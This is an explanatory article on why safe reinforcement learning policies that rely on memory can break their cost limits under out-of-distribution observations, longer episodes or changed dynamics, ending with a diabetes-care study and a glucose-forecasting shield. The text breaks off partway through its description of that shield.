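# Out-of-distribution observations and the failure of safe reinforcement learning policies that rely on memory

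## What are safe reinforcement learning, partial observability and memory?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the learning procedure shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have used the method for tasks such as playing video games, navigating robots and distributing power.

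Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and sets a limit on how much harm the agent may cause. An agent can stay within that limit at the end of training and still exceed it later, when a sensor fails or the surroundings behave differently than they did in training. The problem is worse when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, because it must then act on a memory of past observations, any of which may be misleading.

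### Reward, cost and the safety limit

A navigation task from *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) illustrates these terms. An agent must cross a grid of 16 by 16 cells. At each step it moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put. With a probability of 5%, it instead moves to a random neighbouring cell, which simulates sensing and control errors. Eight obstacles each move to a random neighbouring cell at every step. The agent can pass through an obstacle, but each hit counts as harm. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the destination and loses one point for every action, so a crossing in 40 actions earns 960.

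The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network that takes the current situation as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights, and in most of the work discussed here the weights stay fixed once the agent is in use. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, which here means one crossing.

If the agent could see the whole grid, the task would be a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the positions of the agent and all the obstacles), a set of actions, a reward, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, earlier states don't help to predict the next one, so it doesn't matter how the obstacles reached their positions.

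A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the cost and the limit. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ for the cost (1 for a hit, 0 otherwise), $\pi$ for the policy and $d$ for the safety limit. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Jeddi and colleagues set $d$ at 10 hits per crossing for the moving obstacles. In tasks without a fixed end, researchers commonly multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that the sums stay finite.

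If each hit merely took five points off the reward instead of counting as a separate cost, the agent would accept any hit that saved it six moves, however many hits it already had. A limit on the separate cost prevents such trades beyond a certain point. But the limit applies to an average, so a policy that hits nothing in half of its crossings and 20 obstacles in the other half averages 10 and satisfies the constraint. The average also depends on the environment. In a grid with faster obstacles, the same policy has a different expected cost, which the training constraint does not bound.

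### A window instead of the whole grid

In the version with moving obstacles, the agent sees only a window of 5 by 8 cells that moves with it, which covers 40 of the grid's 256 cells. The destination and most of the obstacles may lie outside the window.

This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The states and transitions are the same as before, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, and an observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. If the task has a cost and a limit on it, the objective is also the same as above. However, the policy can now use only the history $(o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of everything the agent has observed and done.

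The agent uses its history as well as the current window because the best action may differ even when the window looks the same. For example, if the agent stands still and sees an obstacle on the left edge of the window, away from the corners, and the window is empty one step later, the obstacle can only have moved one cell to the left. The agent can therefore work out exactly where the obstacle is. After another step with an empty window, the obstacle is in one of three cells with equal probability. An agent that had seen no obstacle for a long time would see the same empty window, but moving left would be much safer for it.

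The ideal summary of a history is a belief, a probability for every possible state. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give the standard rule for updating it:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \ \propto\ O(o_{t+1}\mid s')\ \sum_{s} P(s'\mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum moves each possible state forward through the transition function $P$. The factor in front, from the observation function $O$, then lowers the weight of states that fit the new observation badly. The rule is exact only if $P$ and $O$ are right. A faulty sensor makes $O$ wrong and faster obstacles make $P$ wrong, and either error carries into later beliefs because each update starts from the previous belief. A trained network has no explicit $P$ or $O$, only whatever approximation of this calculation worked on the training data.

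Hiding information from an agent can lower the reward it earns within a safety limit, even when it reasons well. Zaccaria and colleagues measured this effect on a 7 by 7 grid where the agent receives one of five labels (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe, goal) in place of its position, and the label is sometimes wrong. When the agent knew its position, the best policy within the safety limit earned a reward of 4.162. With only the labels, the best policy that their planner found earned 3.426, about 18% less. Removing the limit raised the reward to 3.898, but the expected cost rose to 1.302, nearly double the limit of 0.692. The planner knew the exact dynamics, so poor learning cannot explain much of the 18% gap.

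Memory cannot always close such a gap. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game Battleship. A player who is told only whether the last shot hit must remember where all the earlier shots went. Perfect memory recovers that record, but the positions of the ships stay hidden. Similarly, no memory can locate an obstacle in the grid that has never entered the window.

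An agent can limit its memory to the last few steps. In the 7 by 7 grid, policies that used only the current label earned a reward of 1.599 and exceeded the cost limit by 0.682. Policies that also used the four preceding labels and actions earned 3.329 and exceeded the limit by 0.237. These figures are averages over all the policies that training passed through, which partly explains why even the better policies exceed the limit. But a window of five labels and four actions already has $5^5 \times 4^4 = 800{,}000$ possible contents, so a table with one entry for each soon becomes unmanageable as the window grows.

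Using a short window also assumes filter stability, meaning that differences between beliefs about the distant past fade at a steady rate as new observations arrive. Some tasks violate this assumption, such as the passive T-Maze, a standard memory test. At the first step, the agent sees a cue for which way to turn at the end of a long corridor, and no observation along the way repeats it.

### Three ways to store a history

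A history grows with every step, but a policy network usually expects an input of fixed size, so a memory model is placed between them. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory model as a function that turns the history into a substitute for the missing state, which the policy then uses as if it were the full state. If the substitute is wrong, the policy has no separate way to detect the error.

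A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers $h_t$, of fixed length, and rewrites it at each step from its previous value and the new input $x_t$ (the latest observation and the last action). In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, the update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t ,$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new content and $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the list ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). The network computes both from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. A gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value. If it stays at 0.1 for 20 steps, about 12% of the original value remains, while a gate near zero can hold a value almost indefinitely. Training has to discover which observations deserve to last.

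State-space models also carry a state of fixed size, but update it linearly. In the notation of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t ,$$

with matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ that training determines, and an output $y_t$ for the rest of the network. Unrolling the recurrence shows what happens to an old input: $x_k$ enters the state at step $t$ as $A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{k+1}B_k x_k$. If the $A$ matrices shrink what they multiply, the input fades, and if they stay close to the identity it persists. The linear form also lets a computer process many steps in parallel, which a GRU does not allow. That matters in reinforcement learning, where training takes a very large number of steps.

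A transformer stores the records themselves. For each record it computes a key and a value, and at each decision it computes a query from the current input. It compares the query with all the stored keys and takes an average of the values, weighted towards the keys that match best:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and the softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1. An observation from 30 steps ago is as easy to reach as one from two steps ago, provided it is still in store.

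Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, calculate that a modest transformer that keeps its full history needs about 6 kilobytes more storage for every step, or about 5 gigabytes after a day of ten decisions a second. The usual way to limit this is to keep only a window of the most recent records. The model can't give any weight to records outside the window, so it loses the T-Maze cue if the window is much shorter than the corridor. Recurrent models avoid this sharp cut-off, but they compress the whole history, including the most recent steps.

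### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

An observation, a history or an environment is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike what the training process produced. The term covers several different situations, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

The most obvious is a corrupted or novel observation. In the grid, part of the window might go blank, or an obstacle might have a shape that never occurred in training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) simulates such faults in a lunar-landing game by adding noise to the readings or setting some to zero at random. Real faults are often less random. For example, dust on a camera lens distorts every image in the same way. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and uses the term sensory anomaly for any fault that alters what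 the agent observes without changing how the environment works. Such a fault can make a fully observable task partially observable by hiding something that used to be visible.

Familiar observations can also arrive in an unfamiliar order. Mittag and colleagues replace each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier, as a slow communication link would. The lander might well have produced each of these readings in normal flight, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. In the grid, the agent would avoid the obstacles' earlier positions instead of their current ones. The *POPGym Arcade* experiments of Wang and colleagues include a purer case, in which they shuffle only the first few observations of an episode. A policy without memory acts only on the current observation, so the shuffling would not affect its later choices, and any later change in behaviour must come through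 the memory.

The dynamics can also change, which Nasvytis and colleagues call a semantic anomaly. The sensors still work, but actions have different consequences. For example, the grid's obstacles start moving two cells at a time, or the agent slips on 20% of its moves instead of 5%. The lunar-landing tests include an engine control that sticks on one command and a change in the physics that builds up over 200 steps, slowly enough that the first steps look almost normal. Changed dynamics usually soon lead to novel observations too, because the agent's actions determine what it observes next. A lander with a stuck engine, for instance, soon drifts into positions that did not occur in training.

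An episode that runs longer than those in training is the easiest case to overlook, because it can happen when nothing is wrong with the sensors or the environment. Wang and colleagues, who also made the storage calculation, trained agents on 500-step tasks in a dark room with a hidden key and door, then let them continue for 4,000 steps, in some runs with the same layout throughout. Agents whose memories kept growing got worse at the task during these longer runs.

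Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose the unexplored states hypothesis to explain why recurrent models fail on long sequences. It holds that the memory state reaches values that never arose in training, and the rest of the network has not learned to use them. In one state-space language model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), the spread of the values in the state had almost doubled by position 8,192. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then continued training with sequences that started from the final memory state of another sequence. After 500 of these steps, about 0.1% of the original amount of training, models trained on 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. These were text models, and the remedy may not work as fully for policies, because a policy's errors alter its own later inputs.

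### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An agent that could recognize situations it isn't equipped to handle could slow down or hand over control. Most attempts to build such an agent begin by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) gives the usual definitions for a reinforcement learning agent. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the agent has not observed enough data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data does not reduce it. In the grid, uncertainty about a visible obstacle's next move is aleatoric, while uncertainty about how a kind of obstacle absent from training will behave is epistemic.

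Partial observability blurs the line, because hidden information looks like randomness to an agent that cannot see it. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark of random environments, separates the two with a standard identity. For a next state $s'$, an observation $o$ and an action $a$,

$$\text{Var}[s'\mid o,a] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{Var}[s'\mid s,a]\big] + \text{Var}_{s}\big[\mathbb{E}[s'\mid s,a]\big],$$

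where $s$ ranges over the states that could lie behind the observation. The first term is true randomness and the second comes from not knowing the state.

Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that an obstacle sits just outside a cell at the edge of the agent's window. If it is there, it enters the cell with probability 1/4, so the overall chance is 1/8 and the variance is 7/64. Of this, 6/64 is true randomness and 1/64 comes from not seeing whether the obstacle is there. More training crossings would reduce neither part for an agent that looks only at the current window, so both count as aleatoric for that agent. Memory of where the obstacle went would remove the 1/64. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on the model's inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) and *JUCAL* (2026) both make the general point that tracking or measuring more variables can make apparent noise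 predictable.

More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the part that more data removes. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. All the training data comes from region 0, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In region 1, the label is the result of the coin flip. Predicting a label in region 1 therefore involves one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. No amount of data from region 0 reduces this uncertainty, but a single sample from region 1 removes it entirely.

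This example is artificial, but the situation it describes is typical of OOD conditions. An agent trained among obstacles that move at random learns nothing about obstacles that chase it, however many crossings it completes. Including a small share of relevant samples may not help much. If each training sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from region 1, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 5,000 do, which would leave the agent knowing no more about the coin than when it began.

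## Why can a policy that met its safety limit in training break it later?

A policy that meets its safety limit in training can exceed it when the environment changes, as in the example of the grid with faster obstacles. Lagrangian penalties, constrained policy optimisation and Lyapunov functions enforce the limit with varying strictness, but none of them guarantees that the policy will stay within it in a changed environment.

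### Three ways to enforce the limit

Lagrangian methods put a price on cost. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and the algorithm adjusts the price $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected total cost of the current policy, $d$ is the safety limit and $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. This avoids having to choose the right weight in advance, which is hard. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed weights. With a weight of 1 it incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

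An adjustable penalty weight lags behind the policy. The same robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its constraint violations then spiked before the weight could catch up. Theory guarantees a safe policy only once training has converged, and provides little assurance about earlier policies.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update, the algorithm collects episodes with the current policy and estimates how small changes to it would alter the reward and the cost. It then picks the change with the best predicted reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within the limit and that the new policy stays within a distance $\delta$ of the old one. For a policy that solves this problem exactly,

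$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $A$ measures how much one action by the new policy can change the expected cost under the old one. The allowance on top of $d$ can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $A = 0.01$, it is about 14.

In the experiments, CPO did much better than this bound suggests, and on the simplest tasks it held the cost almost exactly at the limit. But the practical algorithm solves the problem only approximately and works from samples. According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), CPO guarantees the constraint as the number of samples approaches infinity, but in practice it tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it because its cost estimates are noisy.

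The third approach replaces the limit on a whole episode with a condition on each step. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the idea from control theory, where engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a system is stable. In safe reinforcement learning, a Lyapunov function $L$ assigns each state a non-negative number that acts as an allowance for future cost. It must satisfy

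$$c(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\big] \le L(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(s_0) \le d,$$

where $s_0$ is the first state and the expectation covers both the policy's choice of action and the next state $s'$. In words, the cost of this step plus the expected allowance at the next state is at most the allowance now. Applying the condition again at $s'$, and then at every later state, shows that the expected cost of the whole episode is at most $L(s_0)$, and so at most $d$.

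To construct $L$, the algorithm needs a policy that already meets the limit. The expected remaining cost of that policy satisfies the condition with equality. If the policy is expected to take 2 hits over 60 steps and the limit is 5, the algorithm can spread the 3 spare hits across the steps, adding 0.05 to the allowance for each. With this larger allowance, it looks for a policy that earns more reward and still satisfies the condition, then repeats the process from that policy.

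Each new policy is safe if the previous one was, provided the calculations are exact. When neural networks are used, safety depends on the estimation errors being small. In tests on a 25 by 25 grid, Chow and colleagues found that once their algorithms had reached a safe policy, later policies stayed safe. A follow-up for continuous actions, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019), guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies the constraint at every update. The method needs a safe policy to start from, but Jeddi and colleagues point out that nobody knows one in advance for many complex tasks. They later combined the method with a transformer memory.

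### What the guarantees leave out

The Lyapunov condition depends on the training environment because its expectation uses that environment's transition probabilities. Suppose $L$ is 1 in the agent's current cell, 0.5 in the cell it wants to reach and 10 in a dangerous cell where it lands if it slips. The current cell has no cost. If the agent slips 5% of the time, the expected allowance after the move is $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 10 = 0.975$, which is below 1, so the move is acceptable. If it slips 20% of the time, the expected allowance is 2.4 and the same move violates the condition. The agent cannot detect this from $L$, which still has its old values.

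All three methods also estimate future cost, usually with a neural network trained on situations the agent visited. Training pushes the estimates towards the observed costs in those situations, but it doesn't correct them on inputs unlike any of those situations, where they may be far too low. The policy network has the same problem, because it outputs action probabilities for any input, including a corrupted one. After training, a Lagrangian or CPO policy usually runs with no further check on cost. Jeddi and colleagues add that neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data.

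In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) describe the guarantees of safe reinforcement learning methods as dependent on the training distribution. When they tested trained policies on unseen simulated diabetes patients, they found frequent safety violations.

### How small a change is enough?

A simple average shows how a few unfamiliar episodes can break the limit. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 4 in familiar episodes and 20 in unfamiliar ones, and the limit is 5. If a share $p$ of episodes is unfamiliar, the average cost is

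$$4(1-p) + 20p = 4 + 16p,$$

which exceeds 5 once $p$ is more than 1/16, or 6.25%.

That policy stayed below its limit. Training often removes this margin, because when risk brings reward, the best policy uses its whole cost allowance. If familiar episodes cost 4.9 instead of 4, the policy breaks the limit once more than about 1 episode in 151 is unfamiliar. If they cost exactly 5, any unfamiliar episodes put it over the limit. A method that tracks the limit closely, as CPO did on the simplest tasks, therefore leaves less protection against change than one that stays well below it.

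The dynamics can also change slightly in every episode. Let $P$ be the transition probabilities in training and $P'$ those in use. Suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation for every state and action, so the probability of any event at the next step changes by at most $\varepsilon$. If the cost of each step is between 0 and $c$, the expected discounted cost from any state is between 0 and $c/(1-\gamma)$.

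To see how far the total can move, change the environment one transition at a time. Start with $P$ throughout, then use $P'$ for the first transition only, then for the first two, and so on. Switching transition number $t$ moves at most $\varepsilon$ of probability between next states. In the worst case, it moves from a state with no future cost to one with a future cost of $c/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting multiplies the effect by $\gamma^t$. Adding up all the switches gives

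$$|J'_C - J_C| \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma} \ =\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 1$, the bound is 9.9. If the transition probabilities change by a tenth of a percentage point, a policy's expected cost could rise from 5 in training to 14.9.

This bound is a worst case, and whether a real system comes near it depends mostly on whether the agent can recover. For example, a robot might never incur any cost in training but, in use, have a 0.001 chance at each step of falling into a ditch, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Its expected discounted cost is about 9.0, close to the bound. If it climbs out after one step instead, the expected discounted cost is about 0.1.

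The bound also applies to policies with memory, as long as "state" includes the contents of the memory. A change in the sensors then counts as a change in the transitions, because it alters what enters the memory. But the bound isn't useful for large faults. The total discounted cost in this example can never exceed 100, and the bound exceeds 100 once $\varepsilon$ is slightly above 1%, which is far less than the change caused by a camera going blank.

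### When the environment itself is the hidden information

The examples so far involve changes in the environment, but a policy can also fail in new situations drawn from the same source as the training ones, even if it can see everything relevant. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) explains this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a picture of a map that shows exactly where the otters are.

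In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. In a new zoo, the map still contains the answer, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better. Training doesn't favor looking through the windows, because that policy is worse in every training zoo.

The task is fully observed in the usual sense, since the map determines where the otters are. But the robot doesn't know how maps relate to locations in zoos it hasn't seen. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a set of possible environments that all agree with the training data. Each test episode takes place in one of them, chosen according to its probability given that data, and the agent doesn't observe which. This makes the task a POMDP, which they call the epistemic POMDP because the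 hidden part comes from epistemic uncertainty. They prove that a policy's expected reward at test time equals its expected reward in this POMDP if the prior probabilities of the environments are right.

Their equation also applies to safety if cost replaces reward. The expected cost at test time is then an average over every environment consistent with the training data, while the training constraint covers only the situations the agent trained on.

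The best policy for such a problem generally needs memory, even when the original task did not. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent guesses the label of an image until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to repeat the same guess for a given image. This works on familiar images, but when the agent mislabels an image, it keeps making the same wrong guess indefinitely.

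Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the game ends after 100 guesses. An agent that always guesses the likelier label makes 30 wrong guesses on average. An agent that remembers its first guess and switches if it was wrong averages 0.3 wrong guesses. The best strategy without memory is to guess each label at random, in proportion to the square root of its probability, which averages about 0.92 wrong guesses.

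To approximate this behaviour, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised differences between them and combined them into one. With 200 training levels per game, the combined policy beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, while the combined policy avoided this decline.

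These experiments measured reward and had no safety limit, so they support the diagnosis more than any particular remedy for unsafe policies. The theory also assumes that the set of possible environments includes the real one. A zookeeper robot with a cracked camera may be in a situation that its prior gave zero probability.

### Would more varied training help?

A natural response is to train the agent in many environments. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical properties, such as friction or mass, for different training runs, and the agent learns one policy for all of them. This can make unfamiliar conditions familiar. In the first worked example, it would lower both the share of unfamiliar episodes and their cost.

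A limit on the average cost across the simulated environments allows a high cost in some of them. If the cost is 2 in nine environments and 30 in a tenth, the average is 4.8. The policy meets a limit of 5, but it would far exceed that limit on a robot whose real conditions resemble the tenth environment.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested domain randomisation with a cost limit on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Both policies met the limit in simulation but violated it by a wide margin in the real world. The result on the Go1 was the same with a different learning algorithm, so the choice of algorithm is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

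Their own method, SPiDR, keeps the varied training but raises the cost of actions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, several simulators with different physical properties predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm measures how much the predictions vary, multiplies this by a constant and adds the result to the cost. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where the predictions vary widely. The justification is a bound similar to the one above, in which the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between the simulated and real dynamics. But As and colleagues average the mismatch over the states the policy visits, so a large mismatch in states it never visits doesn't raise the bound.

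Policies trained this way met the limit on both robots and on six simulated tasks where the test dynamics differed from those in training. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation failed on all six tasks. On the Go1, the two kinds of policy performed about equally well.

These results are encouraging, but the safety proof holds only if the added penalty exceeds the true mismatch, which nobody can check in advance without data from the real system. Disagreement between simulators reflects only the factors that differ among them. If none of them includes ice, they may all predict a normal step on an icy floor. In the simulated race-car task, SPiDR was the only method to meet the safety limit, even though the training simulator lacked some effects present in the test. The penalty can therefore leave enough margin for some omissions, but it is unclear how large an omission it can cover.

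As and colleagues also mention that the best policy under domain randomisation generally depends on the agent's history, which fits the epistemic POMDP argument. For simplicity, they nevertheless chose policies without memory, so their robots could not use the first few steps to work out which conditions they were in.

Much of the other evidence for varied training concerns reward, as Kwon and colleagues point out, and high reward is weak evidence of safety. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a simulated robot arm opening a drawer. A policy trained with domain randomisation but no cost limit scored 99.6% on the task, the same as SPiDR, yet none of its episodes stayed within the joint-strain budget, compared with 84% of SPiDR's. Task scores alone would not have revealed this difference, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to varied training because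 only SPiDR was trained to reduce the strain.

### Would a worst-case constraint help?

A stricter reply is to require the limit to hold in every plausible environment instead of on average. A robust CMDP does this with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines as a set of all plausible transition probabilities, for example those consistent with past data. The problem becomes

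$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, P) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected reward and cost. A policy that solves it meets the limit in the tenth environment of the example above as well as in the other nine.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, illustrate the effect on a small grid with a short path past some obstacles and a longer, safer one. Every move succeeds in training, but the agent sometimes slips in testing. An ordinary constrained method learned the short path, which is safe only if the agent doesn't slip, while their robust method learned the longer one.

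However, worst-case constraints are harder to train with. Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality, which means that the right penalty weight reproduces the solution of the constrained problem. Ma and colleagues show that robust CMDPs can lack this property, so a Lagrangian method may miss the best safe policy. The gap can be small. In their two-state example, with a discount factor of 0.5, an uncertain probability between 0.25 and 0.75 and a required value of 0.2, their formulas give 1.5 for the best safe policy and about 1.51 for the Lagrangian problem. Their alternative method improves the constraint value when the policy violates the constraint and improves the reward otherwise. Its guarantee allows an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the resulting policy may still violate the constraint.

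The choice of set matters more than the choice of algorithm, because the guarantee covers only the environments in the set. A larger set is more likely to include the change that happens, but it may leave no policy that meets the limit. For the robot beside the ditch, if the set allows a 0.001 chance of falling in for every action, the worst-case cost is about 9.0 whatever the robot does, so no policy can meet a limit of 5. The designer would have to raise the limit, rule out the fall or find a way for the robot to climb out.

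Current robust methods seem to help most when the change is mild. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance and scored them on reward. The robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of change and 5.1 points at the most severe, and both groups got worse as the changes grew. Methods did not reliably do best on the type of change they were designed for. In two simulated robot tasks with several changes at once, even the strongest robust methods fell below half of their normal score.

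## How much safety is lost in unfamiliar conditions?

The most direct measurement comes from simulated diabetes care. When safe reinforcement learning policies moved from the patient they had trained on to new patients, time in the healthy glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. In tests on simulated robots, the environment stayed the same, but small errors in the observations raised safety violations from nearly zero to many times the allowed limit.

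### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues built a simulator in which an agent advises a person with diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent recommends a dose of insulin, which lowers blood glucose, and an amount of food, which raises it. Either can be zero. The simulated patients have type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 diabetes without one, and are children, adolescents or adults. In each of these nine groups, they trained every algorithm on one patient and then tested it on nine others.

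The agent receives 14 numbers, including the glucose sensor's reading, its recent trend, the amount of insulin still active from earlier doses and the time since the last meal. It does not receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or rate of food absorption, so two patients with the same 14 numbers may need different doses. Their responses to earlier doses would help to tell them apart, but the policies are small networks with no record of the past beyond those 14 numbers.

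Kwon and colleagues judge the policies by two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index averages the following score over all glucose values $G$:

$$r(G) = 10\,\Big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\Big]^2 .$$

The score is zero near 113 mg/dL and just under 8 at either end of the healthy range. At 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe low glucose, it is 18.5.

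| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
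| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The algorithms enforce the training constraint in different ways. For example, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag use the Lagrangian approach, while CUP and PCPO first improve the policy and then project it back towards the safe region. The choice of method made little difference to how much safety was lost. On the training patients, every algorithm except PCPO had a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5, the levels that Kwon and colleagues give as examples of safe control. On unseen patients, none of them reached either level. Under CPO, unseen patients spent about two and a half more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patients did.

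PCPO scored slightly better on the unseen patients, but it had never learned to control glucose, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a training failure.

### How much of the loss comes from the design?

Training episodes lasted one simulated day, while test episodes lasted seven. This difference cannot by itself explain the gap between training and unseen patients, because the results for the training patients also cover seven days, according to an appendix on the clinical measures. The longer episodes probably matter little for these policies anyway, because their inputs include the time of day but not the number of days elapsed, and they have no memory state that could drift.

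A more serious problem is that the two columns cover different patients. Some of the unseen patients may be hard enough to treat that even a policy trained on them would score below 87%. Training a separate policy on each of the nine other patients would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. Without that comparison, the gap of 8 to 13 points is the drop a user would see, but it may overstate how much better generalisation could recover.

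The drop also looks somewhat smaller in the study's breakdown by type of diabetes. Averaging the three types equally gives CPO a time in range of 80.0% on unseen patients instead of 76.7%. By the same calculation, the seven competent algorithms lose 5 to 12 points. It is unclear why the two sets of figures differ, but both show a loss for all seven.

Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient because data on individual patients are scarce. This gives the policy very little variety to learn from, which makes the test demanding. A policy trained on several patients per group might lose less safety, so the figures may not be typical of other safe reinforcement learning systems. On the other hand, the unseen patients came from the same simulator and age group as the training patient, and real patients could differ in ways that the simulator leaves out.

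Finally, the table does not directly measure violations of the training constraint, which limited a cost made up of penalties for low, high and rapidly changing glucose. Kwon and colleagues found that this cost was related to the risk index, but they report the clinical measures because these don't depend on how they designed the cost. The results therefore show that patients would be less safe, but not how far each policy exceeded the cost limit.

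### A shield that forecasts glucose

To recover some of the lost safety, Kwon and colleagues added a shield that checks the policy's recommendations at run time, without retraining the policy. The shield uses a forecasting model that does receive a history of glucose readings, meals and doses. The model produces several candidate forecasts and combines them with weights fitted to the patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient's hidden physiology without changing the network's own weights.

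What the shield does depends on the current glucose reading:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends fast rescue food (for example, 15 grams of carbohydrate) and blocks insulin, whatever the forecast.
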